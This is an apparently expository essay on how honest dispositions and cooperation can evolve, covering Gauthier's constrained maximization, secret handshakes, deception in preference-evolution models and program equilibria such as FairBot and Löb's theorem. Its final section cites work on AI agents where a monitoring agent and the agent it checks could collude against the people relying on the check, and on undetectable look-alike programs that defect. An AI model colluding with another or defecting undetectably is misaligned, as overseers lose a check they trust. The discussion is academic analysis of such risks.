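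He then worked out how well people would have to judge one another. The payoff is 1 for exploiting a cooperator, *u″* for mutual cooperation, *u′* for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Constrained maximizers make up a share *r* of the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a straightforward maximizer meets a constrained one, he fools and exploits her with probability *q*. In all other cases, both defect and get *u′*.

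Everyone can therefore count on *u′* as a starting point. A constrained maximizer gains *u″* − *u′* when she and another recognise each other, and loses *u′* when a straightforward maximizer fools her. A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − *u′* when he fools someone. Their average payoffs are:

constrained: *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*

straightforward: *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

Constraint pays better if *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) is greater than *rq*(1 − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*qu′*. Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition:

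*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/(*r*(*u″* − *u′*))

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains with what two cooperators gain from each other. The second is the loss from meeting cheats, which grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

Suppose half the population is constrained, *u″* is 2/3 and *u′* is 1/3. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so constrained maximizers have to recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, both kinds earn exactly 0.4. If *q* falls to 0.1, constrained maximizers earn 0.417 and straightforward ones 0.367. The required ratio of *p* to *q* is 2.1 when nine people in ten are constrained, but 11 when one in ten is, so constraint is easier to sustain than to start. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (3, 2, 0 and −1), rescaled to run from 1 to 0, lower the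 required ratio to 2 in an evenly split population.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, pointed out that the calculation omits accidental exploitation, which happens when a constrained maximizer wrongly suspects another who trusts her and defects. He also discussed the limits on the values *p* and *q* can take. For example, if people judge each other separately and are equally good at recognising both kinds, two constrained maximizers who are each right 80% of the time will both be right only 64% of the time. When accidental exploitation is included, constrained maximizers do better than unconstrained ones in an evenly split population if people judge correctly more than 75% of the time. People are far less accurate than that at spotting lies, though they seem to be better at judging character.

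### Objections to Gauthier

Gauthier wanted to show that constraint is the rational choice, and many of his critics attack that claim. He has each person choose a disposition while taking everyone else's as fixed. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, asks what happens if they are not fixed. In the example where *p* is 0.6, *q* is 0.1 and half the population is constrained, a person who becomes constrained might make those around him less scrupulous, because they now have someone trusting to deal with. If the constrained share of the people he meets falls to a quarter, he will earn 0.358, less than the 0.367 he would have earned by staying unconstrained. If people imitated him instead, that share could rise.

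Gauthier also claimed that cooperation yields nothing unless cooperators exclude straightforward maximizers. Sobel gives a counterexample with three players. Row and Column are constrained maximizers, while Level is a straightforward maximizer who always defects. Row gets 3 by cooperating. If he defected too, Column would no longer find it worth cooperating, and Row would get 2. Row and Column therefore do better to stay constrained, even though they know that Level profits from their restraint. Level also does better to stay as he is. Cheating can remain profitable even when others recognize the cheat, if they cannot withhold the benefits from him alone, as when neighbours keep a shared river clean.

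*Deception and Reasons to Be Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 1989) examines how deception complicates Gauthier's argument, since *p* and *q* are averages and some people lie much better than others. Suppose a gifted liar can fool constrained maximizers 40% of the time, while the average cheat fools them 10% of the time. With the numbers above, the gifted liar earns 0.467 by cheating and would earn 0.417 as a constrained maximizer. By Gauthier's calculation, he therefore has a reason to remain a cheat, even though bad liars have a reason to become honest.

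Another problem is that the disposition can stop being useful once it has secured the other person's cooperation. Suppose two people act in turn, and the first has cooperated because he could see that the second was disposed to do the same. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, points out that by Gauthier's own standard of rationality, the second should now drop the disposition if she can, and defect. But if people could drop the disposition at will, having it would give others no reason to trust them.

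MacIntosh considers two ways an agent's disposition to cooperate might last. A mechanism, such as a strong habit, could make her cooperate against her own preferences. Or she may have come to want to cooperate with people like herself more than she wants the extra gain from not cooperating. MacIntosh thinks the second account is right, although it means she is no longer holding herself back, since she is doing what she most wants. Such an agent resembles Aristotle's just man, who chooses just acts for their own sake, except that she cares about dealing justly only with others who share her preference.

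These objections are weaker against the evolutionary argument than against Gauthier's, because selection can favour a disposition that nobody chose. Franssen concluded that Gauthier's argument arguably holds only for a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. That seriously limits a theory of rational choice, but evolutionary theorists study a similar situation, in which a rare new type appears among others whose behaviour follows from their type. The objection about the gifted liar is not weakened, because selection will favour him too, and his children or imitators may learn his skill.

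### Why sincerity might be cheaper

Frank and Gauthier both rely on partners who can see a disposition. Sperber and Baumard's case for sincerity assumes less and rests on the difficulty of behaving well only when it matters. An opportunist has to look for chances to cheat in every situation, including the many that contain none. Suppose one situation in ten looks safe, cheating in it gains him 1, he is wrong about its safety 2% of the time, and each mistake loses him partners worth 20. A chance that looks safe is then worth 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6, or 0.06 averaged over all situations. If the time and attention he spends staying alert in each situation are worth more than that, he would do better to be honest and stop looking.

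This argument is most convincing for small, everyday dealings. If a trustee gets one chance in his life to steal a sum worth 100 on the same scale, he will notice it without being especially alert, and a 2% risk of losing 20 will not deter him. The most profitable character would be sincerely honest about small sums, such as change in a shop, but willing to steal a fortune. Since the chance to steal one may never come, he and his friends may never learn that he would take it.

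Sincere people would still need the separate concern for reputation that Sperber and Baumard describe, because good conduct doesn't guarantee a good name. Suppose a club's treasurer pays an urgent bill with her own money and later takes the same amount from the club's account. A member who sees only the withdrawal may tell others that she is stealing. If she cared only about honesty, she might not think to keep the receipt. A treasurer who also cares how things look will keep it, and will have more partners in the long run. Selection can therefore favour a concern for appearances among honest people. But a dishonest treasurer has the same concern and will also produce receipts, so members can learn little from this habit about whether their treasurer is honest.

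### How visible a disposition has to be

Cooperators do better than defectors only if they recognise defectors often enough. Suppose almost everyone cooperates unless they recognise their partner as a defector. With the payoffs used earlier, two such people get 2 each. A rare defector gets 3 when his partner fails to recognise him and 0 when she does. If partners recognise him with probability *v*, he gets 3(1 − *v*) on average, which is less than 2 if *v* is greater than 1/3. The required probability rises with the temptation to defect. If a defector got 6 instead of 3 for exploiting a cooperator, partners would have to recognise more than two thirds of defectors.

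The players in Frank, Gilovich and Regan's study spotted about 40% of defectors, which just passes the lower test, but they also wrongly suspected about 11% of cooperators. Two conditional cooperators who misjudge each other that often earn 1.78 on average, while a defector who goes undetected 60% of the time earns 1.8. In this example, false suspicion alone removes the advantage of honesty.

How cooperation could start is harder to explain. A lone conditional cooperator of this trusting kind does badly among defectors, because she loses 1 whenever she fails to recognise one. A more cautious kind would cooperate only with partners she recognises as her own kind. Among defectors she gets 0, as they do. When two cautious cooperators meet, each recognises the other with probability *v* and they earn 2*v* on average. They can therefore spread from very small numbers even if they seldom recognise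 each other, as long as nobody else can pass for one of them.

The economist Arthur Robson described this process in 1990 and called it the secret handshake. The newcomers treat everyone else as everyone else treats them, but they signal to each other and then act in a way that is better for both. Early on, the others either do not notice the signal or cannot profit from it. The newcomers need a signal that the existing population is not already using, a limitation that other economists found and that Heller and Mohlin (2019) mention in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*.

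In a Prisoner's Dilemma, mimics can also exploit the handshake. Suppose 40% of the population give the signal and always recognise it. They earn 2 from each other and 0 from everyone else, for an average of 0.8. A rare mimic who gives the signal and then defects earns 3 from each of them, for an average of 1.2. Mimics will spread until the signal no longer predicts cooperation, unless something makes it hard to copy.

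Biologists know the same problem as the green-beard effect, an idea from W. D. Hamilton that Richard Dawkins named. Dawkins imagined a gene that gives its bearers green beards and also makes them help anyone else who has one. The gene would spread, but so would a mutation that kept the beard and dropped the help. Cooperation is safer from such cheats if the sign can't be separated from the behaviour. In a slime mould whose cells gather to form a single body, a gene makes cells stick to other cells that carry it. The cells recognise each other by sticking together, so a cell that doesn't stick can't be mistaken for one that does. Programs that read each other's code could come close to this, because the code a partner inspects also determines how the program acts.

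### Preferences that partners can and cannot see

Economists have generalised these examples with models in which preferences evolve. People in these models act on their preferences, but the payoffs they receive determine which preferences spread. A woman who hates cheating will forgo money she could have made by cheating. Her preference may still spread if people who know about it offer her better terms.

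Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya published the standard results in 2007. Their model allows any preferences to arise and varies the probability that players can see each other's. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018), which extends the model, describes its two extremes. At one extreme, preferences are invisible. Partners can't respond to them, so an unusual preference brings no better treatment, and people who simply maximise their own payoff have the advantage. The only outcomes that can last are Nash equilibria, in which nobody would gain by acting differently alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection.

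If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, only efficient outcomes can last, meaning those with the highest total payoff available when both players act alike. In a population with an inefficient outcome, newcomers can arise whose preferences lead them to behave as the existing members do when they meet one of them, but to do better when they meet each other. This is called the secret handshake, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it prevents mutual defection from lasting.

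In the original model, both results also hold near the extremes, at least when everyone always takes the same action. If players almost always see each other's preferences, a lasting outcome must be efficient, and if they almost never do, it must be a Nash equilibrium. But an outcome that meets the requirement may still not last. Tu and Juang give a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable if there is any chance of seeing the other player's preferences. When that chance is very small, universal cooperation can't last either, because it isn't a Nash equilibrium. The population may therefore never settle.

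This agrees with the result for cautious cooperators, who could invade no matter how rarely they recognised each other. But they were vulnerable to mimics, and the general models have the same weakness. Tu and Juang cite a later model by Pardo in which players sometimes see preferences that their partner doesn't have. If this happens often enough, mutual defection becomes stable again. How accurately players see each other's preferences seems to matter more for starting cooperation than how often they see them.

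### When the ability to deceive evolves too

In the models above, the chance of seeing a partner's preferences is fixed. But if visible preferences bring good treatment, selection will also favour people who can fake them. Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences.

Each person in the model has some preferences and a level of sophistication. The lowest level takes no resources, and higher levels take more. A larger brain uses more energy, for example, and someone who spends years learning to manipulate people has less time to learn anything else. When two people of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one deceives the other with some probability. A successful deceiver knows exactly what her victim wants and can make him believe anything she likes about what she is going to do. If she fails, or if the two are equally sophisticated, each sees the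 other's preferences and responds as well as possible.

Heller and Mohlin summarise the conditions for deceivers in a single number, the effective cost of deception. For each level above the lowest, they divide the cost of reaching that level by the probability that someone at that level deceives someone at the lowest, and the effective cost is the smallest of these ratios. They prove that a population in which everyone takes the same action can be stable if and only if the outcome is efficient and no player could gain more than the effective cost of deception by deviating from it. The proof requires that players can punish a partner, which they can do in the Prisoner's Dilemma by defecting.

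With the payoffs used earlier, a deceiver who defects on a cooperator gets 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1. Suppose there are two higher levels. The second level costs 0.6 to reach and deceives a naive person half the time, so the ratio of cost to success rate is 1.2. The third costs 1.2 and works 80% of the time, for a ratio of 1.5. The effective cost is the lower ratio, 1.2, which is more than the gain of 1, so cooperation is stable. A rare deceiver at the second level gets 3 half the time and at most 2 otherwise. After subtracting the cost of 0.6, she averages at most 1.9, while the cooperators around her get 2.

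Suppose instead that the second level lowers an agent's payoff by only 0.3. The ratio falls to 0.6 and the deceiver can earn 2.5 − 0.3 = 2.2, so deceivers spread and cooperation is unstable. Heller and Mohlin also prove that when no two outcomes of a game give a player the same payoff or the pair the same total, all stable populations behave efficiently. Mutual cooperation is the only efficient outcome here, so the population has no stable state, and defection doesn't take over for good either.

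In the stable case everyone stays at the lowest level, because the ability to go higher takes more resources than it brings in. The cooperators are therefore naive, and they are safe only because fooling them takes so many resources. If deception became easier, they would have no defences.

The result depends on the assumption that equally sophisticated people always see each other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin emphasise this assumption because it makes efficiency necessary for stability even where deceiving less sophisticated people is easy. The assumption is not obviously true of people, since two good liars can surely deceive each other. But the model also makes successful deception more powerful than it usually is, and Heller and Mohlin expect the efficient states to remain stable if deceivers have less control over what their victims believe.

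### Efficient outcomes without good characters

These theorems are about how people behave towards each other and show little about whether they are good. To prove that cooperation can be stable, Heller and Mohlin construct a type of person who punishes partners who don't cooperate. When a partner does cooperate, this person doesn't care whether he cooperates too or exploits his partner, and he cooperates because that is the settled behaviour in the population. Within the model, a population of such people gets the same payoffs as a population of honest ones and is just as stable.

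An outcome also counts as efficient regardless of its effect on people outside the game. Heller and Mohlin's examples of situations in which players can punish each other include price competition, where a firm can cut its price to zero. The efficient outcome for two such firms is to keep prices high and share the profits, at their customers' expense. If each firm could see that the other was disposed to keep to this arrangement, the cartel would be more stable, and the firms, like Plato's thieves, would be better able to harm others because they could trust each other.

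Even the players may do badly. Tu and Juang study populations with fixed roles, such as employers and employees, where a stable outcome is efficient only in the sense that nobody could gain without someone else losing. An arrangement in which employers keep nearly all the gains can be efficient in this sense, because any improvement for the employees would leave the employers worse off.

A visible disposition can also benefit its holder because it is unpleasant. Heller and Mohlin mention models in which aggressive bargaining and vengefulness survive. Suppose that pairs of people have 10 to divide and get nothing if they disagree. Most people split it equally, but will accept 3 if the alternative is nothing. A few are stubborn and insist on 7, and everyone can see this. The stubborn get 7 from ordinary people and nothing from each other. If their share of the population is *s*, they earn 7(1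 − *s*) on average and ordinary people earn 5(1 − *s*) + 3*s*. The stubborn earn more as long as they make up less than 40% of the population, so they spread until they reach that share. Everyone then earns 4.2 on average, although they would all earn 5 if nobody were stubborn.

Stubbornness is an advantage only because others can see it and give way. If stubborn people could hide it, ordinary people would still ask for 5, and the two would fail to agree. People could remove this advantage by refusing to accept less than half from anyone, but they would have to be willing to give up 3 to deny the other person 7. Observers might disagree about whether to call this a sense of fairness or spite.

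This mixture is wasteful, so it would not be stable if any preferences could arise. For example, people who were stubborn with outsiders but divided equally with each other could invade it. Economists who find unpleasant preferences survive have often compared only a few kinds of preference in a particular game. According to Tu and Juang, the economist Larry Samuelson criticised this whole line of research for doing so. When more kinds are possible, the waste may disappear, but as the example suggests, the people who remove it need not be any kinder to outsiders.

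Wang and Wu reach a similar conclusion in a model where people also choose their partners. They first consider people who are benevolent in a simple way: they care only about the pair's total earnings, so they value a partner's gain as much as their own. If a partner takes 9 of an available 10, they don't object, because the total is still 10. They can therefore earn less than more selfish types, even though they are free to leave. Giving them a fixed amount of extra concern for themselves doesn't solve the problem, because every such mixture loses to another type in some game.

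Two other kinds of people do at least as well as any competitor when everyone can see everyone else's preferences. The first kind, which Wang and Wu call "morally constrained selfish", want the pair to earn as much as possible, and then want as much of that total as they can get. If their partners take too much, two morally constrained selfish people can leave them, pair up and share equally. The second kind, called "parochial efficient", want the pair to earn as much as possible only when the partner is one of their own kind, and get no satisfaction from dealing with anyone else.

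When preferences are hidden, only parochial people keep their advantage. A morally constrained person who is unhappy with her partner can no longer be sure that a stranger who agrees to join her is like her. He may treat her worse than her present partner does, so she may stay where she is. A parochial person gets no satisfaction from her present partner, so she has nothing to lose by taking the risk, and people like her end up together. In this model, visible preferences therefore allow a less parochial kind of person to prosper, although she still wants the largest share she can get once the pair is earning all it can.

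## How programs that read each other's code can cooperate

In the models above, people see each other's dispositions with some probability, but the models don't specify how. Computer programs offer an obvious way, because a program's text determines what it does and a partner can read that text. Tennenholtz built a theory of games on this fact in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). He took the idea from John von Neumann, who explained in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

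In Tennenholtz's games, each player submits a program without seeing what the others submit. Each program then reads the others' code and chooses an action for its owner. In his example, two programmers decide whether to let the public use their disk space, and each would like the other to allow it while keeping his own space private. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player gains by submitting a different program.

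### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit it get 2 each. If one of them submits any other text, Tennenholtz's program defects and that player gets at most 0. Neither can gain by switching, so this is a program equilibrium. The players meet only once and need neither reputations nor a court to enforce an agreement.

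The program also solves the green-beard problem of mimics, which display the sign without cooperating. Here the sign is the program's whole text, including the lines that produce the behaviour, so any program that copies the sign also cooperates.

It matters that each program responds to the other's text rather than its action. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, illustrate the difference with two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. The shops cannot both keep their promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Two people who each promise to copy the other's action have a similar problem, because they would keep their promises equally well by both cooperating or by both defecting. By contrast, the texts of two programs exist before either program acts.

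Under the exact-copy rule, programs defect even over differences that don't matter. Suppose one programmer adds a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. The two programs now defect against each other and their owners get 0, although neither program has become less trustworthy. Critch (2016) calls the test for identical programs a fragile condition. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but would have to judge each one in advance and make sure it would cooperate with the new, longer program.

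### Cooperation by proof

A better program would respond to what its partner does, regardless of how the partner's code is written. The simplest way would be to run the partner's program and copy its action. But if both programs work this way, each has to run the other before it can act, and neither will ever finish.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which uses the text of both programs to look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it. If there is such a proof, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Their FairBot has unlimited time to search. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a version that could run on a real computer, called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It checks every possible proof up to a length of *k* characters and defects if it finds no proof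 of cooperation.

Nobody can exploit either program. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate with it. If the proof system is sound, meaning that everything provable in it is true, the partner does cooperate. FairBot therefore never gets −1, whatever program it meets. The players in Frank, Gilovich and Regan's study, by contrast, missed most of the defectors.

Self-deception doesn't help against FairBot either. The manager who wrongly believes she is fair can pass an interview because her answers match her beliefs. A proof about a program concerns what the code does, and a false self-description in the code wouldn't change that. But the proof covers only how the partner treats FairBot, so a program that cooperates with anyone able to read its code and cheats everyone else would pass.

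FairBot also defects against some programs that would have cooperated with it. If *k* is 10, no useful proof fits within the limit, and DUPOC defects even against a program whose only instruction is to cooperate. A larger *k* solves that case, but it may not help a program that would always cooperate if its code is too tangled for anyone to prove this. Like Glaucon's just man, this program is good but is treated as a bad one. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in DUPOC rewarding only cooperation it can verify, because this gives programmers a reason to write code that others can understand.

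### Why two FairBots cooperate

The outcome is harder to see when FairBot meets another FairBot. The first cooperates only if it can prove that the second will, and the second only if it can prove that the first will. A proof would apparently have to show that the first proves that the second proves that the first proves something, and so on without end. No finite proof could do this, which suggests that both will defect. Critch and colleagues asked roughly a hundred computer science students and faculty what would happen, and about 95% gave this answer.

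In fact, both programs cooperate. The reason is a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic:

*If the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S.*

This is surprising because the sentence in quotation marks seems to mean only that a proof of S would be reliable, without providing one. Löb showed that a system can prove a sentence of this kind only if it can also prove S itself.

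Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two FairBots with different source code. Let A be the statement "the first program cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second program cooperates with the first". The argument has six steps.

1. The first program cooperates if it finds a proof of B. So if B is provable, A is true. In the same way, if A is provable, B is true. Both facts follow from the code, so the proof system can prove them.
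2. Therefore, if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of A and a proof of B from it.
4. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
5. Step 4 is the promise that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in the place of S. So "A and B" is provable.
6. Each program's search therefore turns up a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

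The argument doesn't depend on the two programs having identical text, so it still holds if one contains an extra comment or is written in a different programming language. Barasz and colleagues show that the programs can even use different proof systems, provided that these have enough in common.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians know how to construct within arithmetic. Critch and colleagues outline how this works for cooperation, using a sentence Ψ defined as "If Ψ is provable, then both programs cooperate".

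1. Suppose Ψ is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Together with Ψ itself, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. If it is provable that both programs cooperate, they do cooperate, because their code makes them do so.
3. So if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate. This is exactly Ψ, which means that the first two steps have proved it.
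4. Since Ψ is provable, it follows from Ψ that both programs cooperate.

These steps assume that the programs have unlimited time. In his 2016 paper, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two copies of DUPOC cooperate if *k* is large enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) separates two requirements for an equilibrium, that the programs cooperate with each other and that neither player can gain by switching programs. Löb's theorem guarantees the first. The second holds because FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no program gets more than 2 against it.

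*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* gives a shorter argument that needs no self-referring sentence. Call a group trustworthy if it would cooperate whenever there was a proof that it would, and suppose that its members cooperate once they have a proof that the group is trustworthy. A group that cooperates is automatically trustworthy, so a proof that the group cooperates would also give the members a proof that it is trustworthy, and they would cooperate. The group is therefore trustworthy, and since this argument proves that it is, the members cooperate.

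DUPOC searches for proofs in alphabetical order, which takes far too long to be practical. Critch and colleagues reply that the order doesn't affect the result, and that programs that happen to try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. They suggest that human institutions could do something similar. Two companies could inspect each other's rules and staff, then sign a document stating that each will cooperate once it knows the other will, and that both can see this from the records. The document isn't a legally enforceable contract, and it works only if the companies really have the policies it describes.

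### Trusting programs and prudent ones

Critch and colleagues also consider CUPOD, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. It seems kinder than DUPOC, and it never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that its partner defects too. But when *k* is large, two CUPODs defect against each other. If there is a proof that they will both defect, they will, and Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists. Both get 0, while two of the more suspicious DUPOCs get 2 each.

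CUPOD does even worse against DUPOC. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves this by symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DUPOC into CUPOD, and it turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions when they meet. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect. It gets 3, and CUPOD, which cooperates by default, gets −1.

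FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators because it can prove that they will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault, since FairBot gets 2 when it could have defected and got 3, so they designed another program, PrudentBot. It cooperates only if it can prove that its partner cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. Unconditional cooperators fail the second test, so PrudentBot exploits them. It still cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and no program can exploit it.

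PrudentBot examines its partner more thoroughly than FairBot does, because it also checks how the partner would treat another program. It uses this information to identify partners that won't retaliate, and defects against them. A person who behaved this way would deal honestly with anyone who could retaliate and cheat everyone else.

The second test is also harder. To prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search will fail, and a system of arithmetic can't prove this without assuming that the system is free of contradictions. Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot use a stronger system for this test. A stronger system no longer solves the problem when the length of proofs is limited. According to Duclaux and colleagues, whether two PrudentBots with this limit cooperate or defect depends on the length of the shortest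 proof that a search has failed, which is an open question.

### Cooperation by simulation

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do. Running one is much easier, so it would help if two programs could run each other without going on forever.

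Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way for programs that read each other's code to cooperate. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies what that program does.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and two players both submit this program. The first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each run has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain is 20 runs long on average. The last run cooperates without running the other program. Each earlier run copies the action of the run it started, so both submitted programs cooperate and both players get 2. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. Here the repetition is simulated, before either player makes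 a real move.

The small chance of cooperating outright makes the program slightly exploitable. If one player submits a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates with it 5% of the time and loses 0.05 on average. The defector gets 3 in those cases and 0 otherwise, so he averages 0.15, far less than the 2 he would get by submitting a cooperative program. If his program cooperates with probability *p*, his average payoff is 3(0.05 + 0.95*p*) − *p*, or 0.15 + 1.85*p*, which is highest when *p* is 1.

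Simulation, like proof, ignores harmless differences in the code. The two methods also work together, as Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), so programmers need not agree on a method, let alone write identical code. Suppose FairBot meets the simulating program. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulating program, because it either copies FairBot or cooperates outright. So if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so both programs cooperate.

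Simulation is harder in larger groups. With three players, each program has to run two others, and each of those has to run two more. If ε is 0.05, every run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so there are about 600 runs ten levels down. Simulating one partner chosen at random doesn't always work, because if that partner defects, the program can't tell whether it is cheating or punishing the third player for cheating. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how many levels there will be. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that only simulate each other can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

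### Fair and unfair bargains

Tennenholtz's programs can sustain many outcomes. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, because a player whose partner defects can defect too. Tennenholtz proved that any payoffs the players could produce by acting independently, with or without randomising, can arise in a program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least her threat point. All players submit the same text, which lists what each player does if the texts match and how the others will punish any player whose text differs. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems, after a similar one about repeated games.

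Kalai and colleagues proved a fuller version for two players, which also covers payoffs that require coordination. Suppose two people can each fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If both give way, they get nothing. If only one fights, he gets 10 and the other 0. The best fair arrangement is to choose at random who gives way, for an average of 5 each. If they randomise independently, they sometimes both fight or both give way, and the most they can both average is 3.125. In Kalai and colleagues' model, each player commits to a plan and a number between 0 and 1. A rule adds the two numbers, drops any whole part, and uses the remainder to choose the outcome. As long as one player picks his number at random, the other can't influence the result.

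The same kind of cooperation is possible without computers. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorcing couple who can each hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If the lawyers know each other's types, hiring a flexible one is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, they get the benefits of cooperation.

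The same theorem covers much less attractive arrangements. Suppose Ann and Bill play the Prisoner's Dilemma with programs that defect if the other's code is not the expected code. Otherwise, Ann's program defects half the time and Bill's always cooperates. Ann gets 3 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 2.5. Bill gets −1 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 0.5.

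This is a program equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching programs alone. If Bill submits any other program, Ann's will defect, and he will get at most 0 instead of 0.5. Even if Ann switches to a program that always cooperates, Bill's will detect the change and defect, leaving her with −1.

Ann could demand still more. If her program defects with probability *q*, Bill gets 2 − 3*q* and she gets 2 + *q*. Bill does better than 0 as long as *q* is less than 2/3. At 0.6, he gets 0.2 and she gets 2.6. Their combined payoff is 4 − 2*q*, so it falls as Ann takes more.

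Bill knows what he is accepting, because his program can read Ann's and calculate exactly how often it will defect. He accepts it because the alternative is worse, as it was for the ordinary people who gave way to the stubborn bargainers in the earlier example. If Bill's program visibly refused to cooperate except on equal terms, Ann would have to accept those terms or get nothing. Readable code makes his refusal as credible as her demand, so it doesn't favour either side.

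The folk theorem shows which arrangements could last once both players had adopted them, but not which ones they will adopt. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property office with a large stack of possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. The players will probably have to talk first. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that it may be desirable to offer only commitments that lead to a limited set of results, such as fair ones. Somebody would then have to decide what is fair, and the players can't settle that just by reading each other's code.

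It also doesn't protect people outside the game. Kalai and colleagues mention the common promise to match any competitor's price. Economists have shown that when all sellers make this promise, each does best by charging the price a monopolist would, even though the promise sounds like a favour to customers.

### Deviations that a partner cannot see

So far, each program has received the other's complete text. Duclaux and colleagues consider what happens when it receives less. For example, a company might let outsiders send questions to its AI model without showing them how the model works, or an agent might know only that its partner belongs to the same family of models. They want to prevent cooperation in some cases, such as when one AI agent has the job of checking another and the two might do better by colluding against the people who rely on the check.

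In this model, a program receives a belief about its partner instead of the partner's code. The belief lists the programs the partner might be, with a probability for each, and depends on which program the partner actually is. Inspection is complete if the list always contains only the partner's actual program, and it reveals nothing if the belief is the same for every partner.

FairBot's guarantee no longer holds after this change. Duclaux and colleagues adapt DUPOC to check each program on the list and cooperate if the ones it can prove cooperative have a total probability above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the list gives 90% to an honest program and 10% to a cheat. The adapted program correctly proves that the honest program cooperates, so it cooperates too, and gets −1 if its partner is actually the cheat.

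To find out when inspection makes no difference at all, Duclaux and colleagues define undetectable deviations. A player has them if, for every program she might submit, every belief it might receive and every action she might want, there is another program that

- looks the same to her partner as the original, and
- takes that action when it receives that belief.

They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria lead only to outcomes that were already equilibria of the ordinary game, in which players can't read each other's code. The theorem applies to pure equilibria, in which each player submits one program instead of choosing among several at random.

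1. Take any pure program equilibrium. Ann's program takes some action and Bill's takes another.
2. Let *x* be the action that would pay Ann most, given what Bill's program does.
3. Since Ann has undetectable deviations, there is a program that looks to Bill's program just like her present one, but does *x*.
4. If she submits it instead, Bill's program receives the same information as before and does the same thing as before. Ann gets what *x* pays against Bill's action.
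5. In an equilibrium she can't gain by switching. Her present action must therefore already pay as much as *x*.
6. The same is true of Bill. Each is already doing what pays best given what the other does, which is the definition of an equilibrium in the ordinary game.

If two actions form an equilibrium of the ordinary game, they can also be the outcome of an equilibrium between programs that read each other's code. Each player can submit a program that takes that player's action whatever code it reads, and neither player will gain by switching programs.

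In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *x* is always defection. If two programs cooperate, each owner gets 2 but could get 3 by submitting a look-alike that defects, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Only mutual defection is left. The same is true even if only Ann can deviate undetectably. By the same argument, her program would have to defect in any pure equilibrium. Bill would then get −1 by cooperating and could do better by submitting a program that always defects.

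Glaucon's ring is an undetectable deviation, because its wearer can change what he does without changing what other people observe. Glaucon expected just and unjust men to use it in the same way, as all players in the theorem do. But he was making a claim about what people want, while the theorem assumes that players choose whichever program gives them the highest payoff. A person who cared about honesty for its own sake could decline to submit the look-alike program. She would then get 2 where others got 3, and people like her would become less common where selection favours higher payoffs.

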